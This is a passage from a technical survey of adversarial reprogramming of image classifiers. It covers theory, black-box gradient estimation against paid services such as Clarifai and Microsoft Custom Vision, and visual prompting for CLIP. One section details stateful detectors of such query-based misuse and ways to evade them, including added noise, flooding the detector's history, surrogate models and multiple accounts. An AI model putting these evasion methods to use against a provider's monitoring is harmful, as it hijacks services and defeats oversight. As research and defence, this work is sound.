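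Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, offer a newer theory, also about the loss. They treat the reprogrammed network as extremely wide, so training behaves like a simpler method that depends only on how similar the network's parameter gradients are for each pair of target images. These similarities form a matrix, and the larger its smallest eigenvalue, the lower the training loss must be. (Each eigenvalue measures how easily training can fit one particular combination of labels, and the smallest belongs to the hardest combination.) Under further assumptions, this eigenvalue is larger when the corresponding one for the source task is larger, which would explain why better source models often work better when reprogrammed. Chung and colleagues criticise earlier theory, including that of Englert and Lazić, for relying on overly strict conditions and rough approximations.

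In their own experiments, loss fell without accuracy improving. They padded 24 × 24 images from CIFAR-10 to 32 × 32 and trained the border together with a linear output mapping. With deeper source networks from the VGG family, the target loss fell from 18.4 to 13.5 and then to 5.9, in the direction their theory predicts. Accuracy stayed near chance, at 14.0%, 6.9% and 10.1%. When they replaced the border with a trained layer that could transform the whole image, the same networks reached between 44% and 47% accuracy.

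### Switching units off

Englert and Lazić looked inside the network instead, with their pattern that lowers the input to the unhelpful units and leaves the helpful ones alone. The output of a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units is

N(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x)

Here wⱼ holds the input weights of unit j and aⱼ its output weight. The answer is A if N is positive and B if it is negative.

For example, one network has three inputs and three units. The units' input weights are (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), and their output signs are +, − and −. The new task is to answer A when the first input is 2 and B when it is −2. The other two inputs are noise, and each is either 1 or −1.

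Units 1 and 3 are helpful because a larger first input raises unit 1, which counts towards A, and lowers unit 3, which counts towards B. Unit 2 is unhelpful because a larger first input raises it and it counts towards B. For an A image the network computes (2 + x₂) − (2 − x₂), which equals 2x₂. The first input cancels out, so the answer depends only on the noise.

The pattern p should add nothing to the inputs of units 1 and 3, and −5 to the input of unit 2. This gives three equations:

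p₁ + p₂ = 0, p₁ − p₂ = −5, −p₁ + p₃ = 0

The solution is p = (−2.5, 2.5, −2.5). With it, unit 2 receives at most 3 − 5 = −2 and stays off for every image. The output becomes 2 + x₂ for A images, which is at least 1, and −(2 + x₃) for B images, which is at most −1.

| Input | Correct answer | Score without pattern | Score with pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | A | 2 (A) | 3 (A) |
| (2, −1, 1) | A | −2 (B) | 1 (A) |
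| (−2, 1, −1) | B | −1 (B) | −1 (B) |
| (−2, −1, 1) | B | −3 (B) | −3 (B) |

The construction also shows why the width is limited. Three units give three equations, and a pattern with three values can satisfy them. A fourth unit would add a fourth equation, and usually no pattern would solve all four. The full theorem covers random weights and a target task whose two classes are opposite strings of black and white pixels, with each pixel sometimes flipped at random. Englert and Lazić chose this task because most pixels in MNIST are nearly black or nearly white. Williams and colleagues use the same mechanism in their proof about networks that learn only biases. A very wide random network almost certainly contains a good approximation of any given small network, and sufficiently negative biases turn off all the other units.

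The first-order account works badly on this example. Without a pattern, units 1 and 2 are on for every A image and only unit 3 is on for every B image. The loss gradients are negative multiples of (0, 1, 0) for A images and positive multiples of (1, 0, −1) for B images. No two gradients have opposite signs in any coordinate, so r is exactly 1. The recommended pattern −sign(g) is (−1, 1, 1), which differs from the working pattern in the sign of its third value. Scaled to the size of the working pattern, it becomes (−2.5, 2.5, 2.5), which switches off unit 2 but also adds 5 to the input of unit 3. The image (2, 1, 1), which the network had classified correctly, now scores −1. The initial gradient depends on which units are on at the start, and a useful pattern changes which units are on. Training can adjust to this change because it recomputes the gradient after each small step.

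### Training that removes the room to manoeuvre

Englert and Lazić also prove that some training makes a network impossible to reprogram for many tasks. The network again has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and it is trained indefinitely in very small steps on source data with two orthogonally separable classes. This means that if you multiply the matching pixel values of any two examples and add up the products, the sum is positive when the examples share a class and zero or less when they don't.

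Under these conditions and mild ones on the starting weights, every hidden unit ends up in one of three states. It points in a direction v₊ that depends only on the positive examples, or in a direction v₋ that depends only on the negative ones, or it is zero. Up to scale, the whole network computes

N(x) = max(0, v₊ · x) − max(0, v₋ · x)

however many units it started with. A pattern adds one constant to v₊ · x and another to v₋ · x, and can do nothing else.

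Two constants are not enough. In the target task, an image x with answer A is as common as its mirror image −x with answer B. To get x right, v₊ · x plus the first constant must exceed v₋ · x plus the second. To get −x right, −v₊ · x plus the first constant must be less than −v₋ · x plus the second. Adding the two conditions eliminates both constants and leaves (v₊ − v₋) · x > 0. If most A images in the target task have a negative product with v₊ − v₋, no pattern gets both members of most mirror pairs right, and accuracy stays close to 50%.

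The theorem puts a number on this. With d input values, a pixel-flipping probability of ½ − τ, and an angle α between v₊ − v₋ and the direction that separates the target classes, accuracy is at most

½ + ½ · exp(−2dτ² cos² α)

when the two directions are opposed. For 784 inputs, a flipping probability of 0.4 and an angle of 120 degrees, the limit is 51%.

The failure depends on the label mapping. Swapping the two labels turns the opposed tasks into favourable ones and vice versa. For any mapping fixed in advance, about half of the possible directions fail, but the theorem doesn't rule out choosing the mapping after seeing the task.

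The result resembles the linear-model argument because training has made the network resemble a linear model. It started with many units pointing in random directions, any of which a pattern might have switched on or off, and ended with two. This can't be the direct cause of the failure on Chinese digits, because those networks were deeper and their source training lasted only ten passes over the data. Few real image collections are orthogonally separable either. Englert and Lazić suggested testing whether long training has the same effect in practice, but did not do so.

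### Why untrained networks seemed to fail

Zheng and colleagues also tried AlexNet and EfficientNet with random weights. Accuracy stayed below 30% in all four tests, and the pattern for EfficientNet did not improve on the starting accuracy. They concluded that reprogramming usually fails on untrained networks, which agrees with most of the 2018 results.

Englert and Lazić traced much of this to batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer shifts and rescales its inputs using a mean and a variance recorded during training. In an untrained network, the mean and variance keep their default values of 0 and 1, so the layer does nothing, and signals pass through without the rescaling that the network was designed to apply at many points.

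Their remedy required no training. They sent a single batch of 50 images of random noise through each network, let every normalisation layer record the mean and variance it received, and froze everything. The weights stayed random. Then they trained a pattern on the 60,000 MNIST training images in 20 passes, repeating each experiment with five sets of random weights. They got the best results by enlarging the digit to fill the input and blending it with the pattern. The digit contributed only about 4.6% of the blend, so it was faintly visible. The average accuracies were:

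| Untrained network | Accuracy on MNIST (%) |
|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 91.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.1 |
| ResNet-101V2 | 90.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 90.2 |
| ResNet-50V2 | 88.8 |
| ResNet-152V2 | 72.0 |

The untrained EfficientNet of Zheng and colleagues had scored 11.8%. The comparison isn't exact, because they used a frame instead of a blend and a twelfth as many training images. But the gap is large, and it undermines the idea that a pattern necessarily reuses something the network has learned. In their 2025 survey, Ye and colleagues define reprogrammability as the capacity to redirect a fixed network so that the new task fits into its learned feature space. An untrained network has no learned features, but it can still classify digits. This may not hold for harder tasks. Accuracy was lower in several cases when Englert and Lazić moved to images of clothing and cursive Japanese characters,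 and they did not try photographs.

### A simple function is not an overfitted one

Success with a pattern is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything useful for the target task. Failure may be more informative, provided the signals are properly scaled. Source training evidently made a difference for AlexNet, which got 90.1% on MNIST after training on ImageNet but 21.8% after training on Chinese digits, about the same as the 20.5% it got with random weights.

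Zheng and colleagues think that reprogramming works best when the target task is simple and the function the network has learned is complex. A large network trained on a small, simple dataset doesn't use its full capacity, so the function it learns stays simple and leaves little for an input pattern to repurpose. The Chinese-digit collection had ten classes and 7,000 training images, compared with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million images for ImageNet.

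They support this with two studies of what happens inside such networks. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found that when a network's capacity is large relative to its training set, many consecutive layers hold nearly the same representation and pass it along. *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015) describes an experiment that disabled one layer at a time in networks whose layers can simply copy their input. About 60% of the layers in the MNIST network contributed almost nothing, but in a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, disabling any of the first 40 or so layers noticeably hurt accuracy.

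*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) describes the same waste in more detail. The team trained a linear probe on every layer of several networks. In a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the probe at the seventh layer already reached 98% of the final accuracy. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, mainly compress the representation until it has about as many independent directions as there are classes. When they trained probes on images from ten CIFAR-100 classes that the network had never seen, the probes in most cases did best just before the tunnel and got worse inside it. A pixel pattern has to act through the whole network, including the tunnel, so a long tunnel could plausibly destroy the differences between Arabic digits before they reach the output. Masarczyk and colleagues used probes, and nobody has yet shown this for reprogramming.

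The experiments leave other explanations open. Zheng and colleagues padded small images with zeros, so the networks trained on digits had probably seen only a blank border where the pattern goes. Networks trained on full-sized photographs had to respond to every part of their input. The networks trained on MNIST reached 45% to 49% on Chinese digits, more than twice the accuracy in the reverse direction, although both source tasks have ten classes. MNIST's larger training set could explain this gap, but the Chinese digits may also be an easier target, since the ImageNet networks scored about seven points higher on them than on MNIST.

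A network that computes a simple function need not be overfitted. If the task is easy, a simple function can reach 99% accuracy on both training examples and new ones. For example, the network in Englert and Lazić's theorem classifies its training data perfectly, but two directions define it entirely, so it stores very little about individual examples. A network that had memorised arbitrary labels would have to be complicated and would do no better than chance on new images.

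The tunnel also has different causes from overfitting. Masarczyk and colleagues found that the deeper layers of the 19-layer network had collapsed to a few directions within the first 75 training steps, long before a network could memorise 50,000 images. The tunnel's length depended on the number of source classes, not the number of source images. The 19-layer network had equally long tunnels when trained on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same number of classes, whereas more images would normally reduce overfitting. Image resolution also matters. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) reports the tunnel in every network trained on CIFAR's 32 × 32 images, but a much weaker one in networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes at higher resolution.

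The two conditions can occur together, because a small training set encourages both, and low accuracy after reprogramming can't distinguish them. Zheng and colleagues did not report how accurately the source models classified their own training images, so the failures don't show whether those networks had overfitted. Using low accuracy as a warning sign, as later work does for hidden backdoors, requires knowing how well a healthy network with the same architecture and source task can be reprogrammed.

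## Reprogramming a model that can only be queried

Training a pattern by backpropagation requires the network's weights, which commercial image services keep private. A customer sends a picture and receives scores for the service's own classes. Someone stealing computing in the way Elsayed and colleagues feared would realistically have only this black-box access. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, learned patterns under this restriction and called the method black-box adversarial reprogramming, or BAR. They kept the padded form of 2018 and let several source classes stand for each target class, usually choosing them by how often the network predicted them before training. The main change is how they obtain the gradient.

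### Estimating a gradient from queries

A customer can't compute the gradient of the loss but can compute the loss itself, which depends only on the returned scores and the known labels. The customer can then change the pattern slightly and query again to see how the loss changes. A border around a 200 × 200 picture in a 224 × 224 input has 30,528 values, so changing them one at a time would take more than 30,000 queries per image at every training step.

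BAR changes all the values at once, in a random direction. It repeats this for q directions and averages the results:

ĝ = (1/q) Σⱼ d · [ f(W + βUⱼ) − f(W) ] / β · Uⱼ

Here f(W) is the loss on a batch of images with the current pattern values W, d is the number of entries in W, and β is a small step, 0.01 in the experiments. Each Uⱼ is a random direction of length 1. Dividing the difference in loss by β gives the slope of the loss along Uⱼ, and multiplying that slope by Uⱼ gives a vector that points in a direction of increasing loss. On average these vectors equal 1/d of the true gradient, so the formula multiplies them by d.

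For example, suppose a pattern has two values and the true gradient is (3, −1). Along the direction (0.6, 0.8) the slope is 1, so the estimate is 2 × 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which has the wrong sign for the second value. Along (0.8, −0.6) the slope is 3, so the estimate is (4.8, −3.6). The average of the two estimates is (3, −1), the true gradient.

Two perpendicular directions are enough to estimate the gradient for two values, but 25 directions are far too few for 30,528. An estimate from 25 random directions typically makes an angle of about 88 degrees with the true gradient, and at 90 degrees it would be useless. Training can still work because the random errors largely cancel over many steps, while the small downhill part of each step adds up.

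Each step uses q + 1 queries per image in the batch, one for each of the q directions and one for f(W). The total number of queries is the number of steps × the batch size × (q + 1).

### Medical images and fine-tuning

Tsai and colleagues chose medical tasks because labelled medical images are scarce. In one they diagnosed autism from 200 × 200 maps of correlations between brain regions, with 1,034 people in the dataset. In another they graded diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale, using 3,000 retina photographs for training. The last was to sort skin lesions into seven types, with 7,800 training images. They treated ImageNet classifiers as black boxes and used 25, 55 and 65 directions for the three tasks. These are the test accuracies in percent:

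| Task | Network | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | BAR | Pattern trained with true gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | ResNet-50 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 70.3 | 73.0 |
| Autism | Inception V3 | 50.2 | 52.1 | 70.1 | 72.3 |
| Eye disease | ResNet-50 | 73.4 | 76.6 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| Eye disease | Inception V3 | 72.1 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 76.4 |
| Skin lesions | ResNet-50 | 72.1 | 76.9 | 81.7 | 82.1 |
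| Skin lesions | Inception V3 | 70.9 | 68.6 | 80.2 | 82.0 |

Losing access to the weights reduced performance by at most 2.7 points in these cases. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2023), who had run the study of Chinese digits, later repeated the eye and skin tasks in *Stateful detection of adversarial reprogramming* and also found gaps below 2 points. With half as many training images, the gap grew to as much as 5.8 points.

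The advantage over fine-tuning is harder to interpret. On the autism data, the fine-tuned networks barely beat always guessing the larger class, which would be right 51% of the time. Two methods designed for this dataset reached 65.4% and 69.4%, so the data contained a usable signal that the fine-tuned networks failed to learn. Tsai and colleagues fine-tuned with one very small learning rate for 50 passes and did not add altered copies of the training images. BAR therefore beat one basic fine-tuning setup on about 930 training images, which doesn't establish that it beats careful fine-tuning.

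The problem with the skin results is that the test set may be imbalanced. About 70% of the original images belong to one class. Tsai and colleagues balanced the training set but did not state whether they balanced the 780 test images. If the test images kept the original proportions, always predicting the most common lesion would give about 70% accuracy, more than the fine-tuned Inception V3 achieved.

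### Two commercial services

Tsai and colleagues also reprogrammed models they couldn't see inside. Clarifai sold a moderation service that sorted pictures into five classes, such as "gore", "drugs" and "safe". Using 25 directions and about 23,800 queries, which cost $23.04, they turned it into an autism classifier with 67.3% accuracy. Grading eye disease through the same service cost $31.68 and reached 72.8% accuracy, slightly below a ResNet-50 they trained from scratch on twice as many images.

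On Microsoft's Custom Vision, a service that trains a classifier on uploaded pictures and keeps the model hidden, they first built a recogniser for 43 traffic signs. They then made it diagnose autism:

| Directions | Queries | Accuracy (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,860 | 48.2 | $3.72 |
| 5 | 5,580 | 62.3 | $11.16 |
| 10 | 10,230 | 67.8 | $20.46 |

(The text of the paper gives 69.15% for the last accuracy.) The bills were low because training was short. The query counts match one pass over the 930 training images (for example, 930 × 11 = 10,230), or about 47 updates of the pattern. The autism test set had only 104 people, so the standard error of these accuracies is between 4 and 5 points. The test set is large enough to show that the method worked, but too small to rank settings that differ by two or three points.

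### Two queries per step

Oh, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *BlackVIP*, used an older estimator called simultaneous perturbation. It changes every adjustable value φ at once, first one way and then the opposite way:

ĝ = [ L(φ + cΔ) − L(φ − cΔ) ] / (2c) · Δ⁻¹

L is the loss, c is a small step, and Δ is a random vector whose entries can be +1 or −1. Δ⁻¹ contains the reciprocal of each entry. For the gradient (3, −1) from before, Δ = (1, 1) gives a slope of 2 and the estimate (2, 2), while Δ = (1, −1) gives a slope of 4 and the estimate (4, −4). The average of the two estimates is again (3, −1).

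Simultaneous perturbation takes two queries per image per step, whatever the number of pixels. Suppose a user trains on 100 images for 300 steps, using every image at each step. BAR with 25 directions needs 100 × 300 × 26 = 780,000 queries, while simultaneous perturbation needs 100 × 300 × 2 = 60,000. At the $2 per thousand queries that Microsoft charged in the 2020 experiment, these would cost $1,560 and $120.

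The run with fewer queries doesn't make the same progress, though, because each step explores one direction instead of 25. BAR's query count doesn't depend on the number of pixels either, and with q = 1 it would also need two queries. The noise, however, grows with the number of adjustable values. Ghiasvand, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ZOMP* that a pair of queries yields a single difference in loss, no matter how many values must be adjusted from it.

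Oh and colleagues therefore reduced the number of learned values. Their method, BlackVIP, trains a small network to produce a pattern from each image instead of learning the pixels of one array for every input, as in the original idea. The network consists of a frozen encoder, pretrained on ImageNet, and a decoder with about 9,000 trainable values, compared with 69,000 for a 30-pixel frame. They also added a form of momentum, which combines each new estimate with earlier ones. On a task with satellite images, momentum raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.1%.

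The BlackVIP experiments used CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a written description and so can classify images by class name without further training. Over fourteen datasets, with 16 training images per class, CLIP alone averaged 57.6%, BAR 61.4% and BlackVIP 64.0%. A frame trained with true gradients reached 71.1%, but the same frame trained with BlackVIP's gradient estimator reached only 58.8%. Three datasets (house numbers, satellite images and counting objects) account for about 84% of BlackVIP's gain over plain CLIP. On the other eleven, the average gain was little more than one point.

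A later version from the same group, described in *Robust Adaptation of Foundation Models with Black-Box Visual Prompting* (Oh, Seo and colleagues, 2024), replaces the pretrained encoder with a simple statistical projection of the image. It needs only about 1,000 trainable values and still averaged 63.5%. The group acknowledges that simultaneous perturbation needs many queries in practice, and a tight query budget removes most of the benefit. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested on thirteen datasets and allowed each method 5,000 loss measurements, each over a whole batch of images. BAR averaged 56.2%, BlackVIP 58.9%, and CLIP without any training 57.3%.

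### Querying the service once

With BAR and BlackVIP, the user also pays for every image classified after training. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this cost with a method called AReS. The user sends each training image to the service once, without a pattern, and stores the returned probabilities. The user then adds a linear output layer to an encoder that anyone can download, and trains only that layer to reproduce the probabilities. Finally, the user learns an ordinary padded pattern for this local model with exact gradients. The local model classifies all new images.

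Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on ten datasets, using CLIP as the service and 16 training images per class. The calls include those for classifying the test images:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Calls to the service (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no training | 57.2 | 0.12 |
| BAR | 61.4 | 612.84 |
| BlackVIP | 62.9 | 754.20 |
| AReS | 65.4 | 0.02 |
| Pattern trained on CLIP with true gradients | 74.4 | 16.82 |

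AReS uses over 99.99% fewer calls than BAR and BlackVIP, but the comparison favors AReS because the other two ran with settings that used about 37,000 and 45,000 calls per training image. Oh and colleagues reported that BlackVIP could roughly double CLIP's untrained accuracy with 10,000 queries, for about $12.

AReS copies some of the service's behaviour into a linear layer and reprograms that copy rather than the service itself. Training fits the pattern to the local model, and the service computes none of the final answers. This is a sensible way to get a cheap classifier, but the result depends heavily on the local encoder.

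On the satellite images, the local encoder did well even without the service. A pattern alone reached 70.6%, a linear probe 73.8%, and the two together 80.1%. AReS reached 85.7%, so querying the service added 5.6 points to the best local result. AReS did worse than CLIP with no further training on photographs of food (68.8% against 85.9%) and on car models (43.2% against 65.2%). Zhang and colleagues also tried a service that specialised in skin images with a local encoder trained on everyday photographs. On skin lesions, the service alone scored 62.5% and AReS scored 63.6%.

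Their theory doesn't remove this limit. They prove that the reprogrammed local model comes close to the reprogrammed service, but they assume that the two models' outputs already agree closely after reprogramming. A user would want to know whether a small local encoder can match a much stronger service that well.

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, on the satellite images. It scored 59.4% with no training, 59.1% with BAR and 60.1% with BlackVIP, while AReS reached 87.2% for $0.30 worth of calls. They conclude that newer models are largely insensitive to the small input changes on which gradient estimation depends. That may be right, but the test also put BAR and BlackVIP at a disadvantage in two ways. GPT-4o did not return class probabilities, so the researchers prompted it to write a confidence score for each class, which is a coarse way to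 measure tiny changes in loss. The two methods also had far fewer training calls. Going by the reported costs, BAR had about 32,000 on GPT-4o and BlackVIP about 48,000, compared with roughly one million and ten million on an open model in the same experiment. On a Clarifai service, where the researchers spent less than on GPT-4o, BAR reached 68.1%, BlackVIP 72.1% and AReS 83.2%.

### How a provider can detect the training

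A customer who estimates gradients sends the provider dozens of nearly identical pictures for every training image that differ only by small random changes to the border. This repetition is unusual, and *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) had proposed using it to catch people who search for adversarial examples by querying. The detector is stateful because it keeps a history of each user's queries instead of judging every picture separately.

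Zheng and colleagues applied the idea to BAR. A small network converts each incoming picture into 256 numbers, placing similar pictures close together. The detector computes the average distance from the new query to its 50 nearest neighbours in the user's history. If this average falls below a threshold, the provider blocks the account, and the attacker has to open a new one with an empty history. The researchers set the threshold so that a random stream of ordinary ImageNet photographs would trigger it 0.1% of the time.

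The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can evaluate the next one, so it can flag at most one query in 51. It made between 83% and 97% of the possible detections. In one eye-disease test with AlexNet, 134,400 queries led to 2,266 detections, so an account lasted about 59 queries. Those 134,400 queries cover a single pass over 2,400 images. The ten passes over 3,000 images that the paper describes would take 1.68 million queries and, at the same rate, about 28,000 accounts.

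Zheng and colleagues then tried to evade their own detector. Adding slight random noise to the images reduced detections to between 47% and 80% of the maximum, but accuracy fell from nearly 80% to about 20%. Stronger noise hid most of the queries from the detector but left the pattern little better than an untrained one. An attacker could also add unrelated pictures to the stream of queries to push the similar ones out of the detector's history. For a history of 10,000 queries and 73 detections, Zheng and colleagues estimated the extra cost at about $1,000.

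It worked better to learn the pattern first on a surrogate, a similar network that the attacker owns. The attacker then needed only a short round of queries to adapt the pattern to the service. For the eye-disease task on AlexNet, 14,400 queries gave 80.0% accuracy and 208 detections. Across all such tests, the detector made 68% to 89% of the possible detections. However, the patterns had already reached 79% to 81% accuracy on the surrogates, so the attacker hardly needed the service.

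These tests gave the detector unlimited memory, which no provider has. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an honest customer who sends 10,000 unrelated photographs would trigger about ten alarms. Customers who send video frames or many shots of one product could trigger more, and *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) lists such unexpected similarity among harmless queries as a weakness of comparing queries one by one. Attackers can also spread near-duplicates over many accounts from the start. *Blacklight* (2020) argues that the original detector misses most of the queries in an attack and is vulnerable to persistent users with several accounts.

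Work on adversarial examples suggests that attackers would adapt. They can tune the size and direction of their changes so that queries stay just outside the similarity threshold. To counter this, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also checks how the model's output probabilities relate from one query to the next. Zheng and colleagues tested neither this kind of evasion nor the stage after training, when the attacker sends each new picture only once, with the finished pattern around it.

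A user of AReS would be even harder to catch, because they send each training picture to the service only once, without a pattern. Detectors for model copying also exist, but *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) attributes their success to the highly similar queries that copying attacks usually send.

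## One shared pattern for CLIP, and the limits of sharing

CLIP, the model in the BlackVIP and AReS comparisons, has no fixed list of classes, so a pattern for it doesn't need an arbitrary pairing of source classes with target classes. OpenAI released the model in 2021 after training it on 400 million images paired with text. One of its two networks, the image encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The other, the text encoder, turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Training moved the embeddings of matching pictures and texts closer together and those of mismatched ones further apart.

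### Sentences in place of a label mapping

To classify pictures with CLIP, the user writes one sentence per class, such as "This is a photo of a cat", and picks the class whose sentence best matches the picture. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Attribute-based Visual Reprogramming for Vision-Language Models*, write the score in this form:

s(x, y) = cos( f_img(x), f_txt(T(y)) ) / τ

T(y) is the sentence for class y, and f_img and f_txt are the two encoders. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as it does with logits. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature τ is a small constant, so dividing by it magnifies differences. Suppose τ is 0.01 and a picture has a cosine of 0.25 with the sentence for "cat" and 0.22 with the sentence for "dog". The scores are 25 and 22, and "cat" gets a probability of e³/(e³ + 1),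 or about 95%. A pattern can therefore change the answer by shifting the cosines by a few hundredths.

The last layer of an ImageNet classifier has one row of weights for each of its 1,000 classes, and these rows stay fixed after training. In CLIP, the embedding of a sentence serves as such a row, so the user can create an output for "tumour" by writing a sentence about tumours. The f_out in the general objective then has no parameters to fit.

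Bahng and colleagues showed how much the pairing can matter in a small test that reprogrammed an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to tell cats from dogs. When an ImageNet dog class (chihuahua) stood for "dog" and a cat class for "cat", the network classified every picture correctly. When they swapped the two, it got 62.5% right, and guessing would have got 50%. Arbitrary pairings had worked well for digits, but here the pattern had to reverse a distinction that the network already made.

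### One frame, twelve datasets

Bahng and colleagues chose their 30-pixel frame by trying alternatives on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten land-use classes. A square patch at a random position did worse than a frame or a patch at a fixed position. Accuracy rose with the size of the pattern up to about 70,000 values and then fell. Even one trained pixel raised CLIP's accuracy by 3 points. Bahng and colleagues suggest the frame did best because the object in a photograph is usually near the centre.

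They then trained one frame per dataset for the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, whose image encoder is a vision transformer. These are the test accuracies in percent, ordered by how much the frame added:

| Dataset | CLIP alone | With frame | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 5.1 | 88.4 | 65.4 |
| Counting objects (CLEVR) | 20.2 | 81.4 | 66.0 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 40.0 | 96.4 | 95.3 |
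| Aerial scenes (RESISC) | 42.4 | 84.5 | 92.3 |
| Textures (DTD) | 43.0 | 57.1 | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
| Flowers | 61.9 | 70.3 | 96.9 |
| Human actions (UCF) | 59.9 | 66.1 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.0 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Scenes (SUN) | 60.0 | 60.6 | 75.0 |
| Food | 79.8 | 78.9 | 84.6 |
| Pets | 85.9 | 85.0 | 89.2 |
| Average | 54.2 | 78.2 | 83.1 |

The top four rows account for about 84% of the average gain of 24 points. On the other eight datasets, the frame added 5.6 points on average, though it lowered accuracy by about one point on food and pets. The frame scored higher than the linear probe on three datasets and lower on the other nine, by an average of 11 points. Fine-tuning the whole model averaged 86.9%.

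Part of the gain over plain CLIP makes up for badly chosen sentences. CLIP alone got 5.1% on house numbers, half of what guessing among ten digits would give. Bahng and colleagues varied the sentences on EuroSAT and found that the frame added more when CLIP did worse with the sentence alone. Anyone comparing a pattern with zero-shot CLIP (CLIP without any training on the task) should therefore try better sentences before crediting the pattern with the whole gain.

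Bahng and colleagues looked for properties of the datasets that predict the gain. They found larger gains on datasets further from ImageNet, which they used as a stand-in for CLIP's unpublished training data. Gains were also larger when the images within a dataset were more alike, which fits the idea that one pattern can't work well for a very varied collection. Both properties could plausibly explain the gains, but the datasets that gained most also started with the lowest accuracy and so had the most room to improve. Twelve datasets are too few to separate these explanations.

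These figures are all from 2022. In an October 2025 comparison that used the same version of CLIP and eleven of the same twelve datasets, the best pattern-based method averaged 83.2%.

### New hospitals and ordinary classifiers

Bahng and colleagues also tested the frame on three datasets whose test images come from a different setting than the training images: tissue samples from different hospitals, satellite pictures from other regions and years, and wildlife photographs from other cameras. The frame averaged 58.1% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for the linear probe, 61.6% for fine-tuning and 26.8% for CLIP alone. The frame did better than the probe on the tissue samples, where the task is to detect tumours (89.8% against 84.9%), but worse on the wildlife photographs (51.7% against 66.7%).

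They argue that frozen weights can't pick up misleading regularities in the target data, so a reprogrammed model should hold up better when the data change. The comparison with fine-tuning supports this, since the gap shrank from 8.7 points on the twelve datasets to 3.5 on these three. The comparison with the probe hardly supports it, since that gap only shrank from 4.9 to 4.5 points and a probe also leaves the model's weights frozen.

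On ordinary classifiers, the frame did far worse than on CLIP. Bahng and colleagues paired the classes arbitrarily and tried three networks on the same twelve datasets:

| Network | Training images | With frame | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 3.5 billion Instagram photos | 32.4 | 71.7 |
| Big Transfer ResNet-50 | 14 million | 32.6 | 72.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 25.7 | 72.5 |

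The Instagram network was trained on more pictures than CLIP, so the amount of training data doesn't explain the difference. The pairing of source and target classes explains some of it. In *Enhancing Visual Prompting through Expanded Transformation Space and Overfitting Mitigation*, Shohei Enomoto later tested the frame on a ResNet-50 with both kinds of pairing. Choosing source classes from the network's predictions instead of arbitrarily raised accuracy on pets from 5.8% to 64.8% and average accuracy from 27.8% to 39.6%, which is still poor.

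### A different mask for every image

Cai and colleagues studied how a shared pattern affects individual images. They applied patterns to pet photographs using full-sized, medium and narrow masks. The medium mask gave the most confident answer for a Sphynx cat, the full-sized mask for an Abyssinian, and the narrow mask for a Bengal. They also compared the loss on each training image before and after training. Fine-tuning lowered the loss on essentially all the images, but a shared pattern raised it on some.

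Their remedy keeps one learned pattern δ and lets a small network decide, for each image, how strongly to apply it at each place:

f_in(x) = r(x) + δ ⊙ m(r(x) | φ)

Here r resizes the image to fill the input, and m is the mask generator, whose weights φ are trained together with δ. The generator can output any number, so the mask is no longer limited to zeros and ones. The method is called SMM, for sample-specific multi-channel masks.

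For the ResNets, the generator is a convolutional network with five layers and 26,499 weights. It shrinks the image by a factor of eight in each direction and outputs a 28 × 28 mask for each colour channel. Each mask value is then copied across a block of 8 × 8 pixels. The vision transformer has a larger input, and its generator has six layers and 102,339 weights.

Cai and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect an improvement. The approximation error of a family of classifiers is the lowest expected loss that any member can reach, minus the lowest that any classifier could reach. A family that contains another can't have a higher approximation error, because it includes every classifier in the smaller family. So they only need to show that SMM can imitate any shared mask.

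Their proof sets the weights in the generator's last layer to zero and its biases to the shared mask. This requires a separate bias for every pixel, but a convolutional layer normally has only one per channel, so with zero weights it could produce only a uniform mask. The conclusion still holds, because the generator can output 1 everywhere while δ is set to zero wherever the shared mask is zero. The array added to each image is then the same as with the shared mask.

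The theorem doesn't cover padding, which shrinks the picture before adding the pattern. On EuroSAT with a vision transformer, padding beat SMM by 95.9% to 93.5%. A lower approximation error also doesn't guarantee better accuracy on new images, since a larger family can overfit more. Cai and colleagues think this risk is small because the generator adds at most 0.23% to the frozen model's parameters. But training never adjusts the frozen weights, so the right comparison is with the number of values in the pattern, to which the generator adds 18% to 23%. Their experiments, in which SMM overfit no more than the shared patterns did, are better evidence that the risk is small.

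Over eleven datasets, SMM averaged 52.5% accuracy with ResNet-18, compared with 46.9% for the best shared layout. The averages were 56.4% and 52.1% with ResNet-50, and 72.4% and 65.2% with a vision transformer. The largest gain was on the flowers dataset with the transformer, where accuracy rose from 57.3% to 79.1%.

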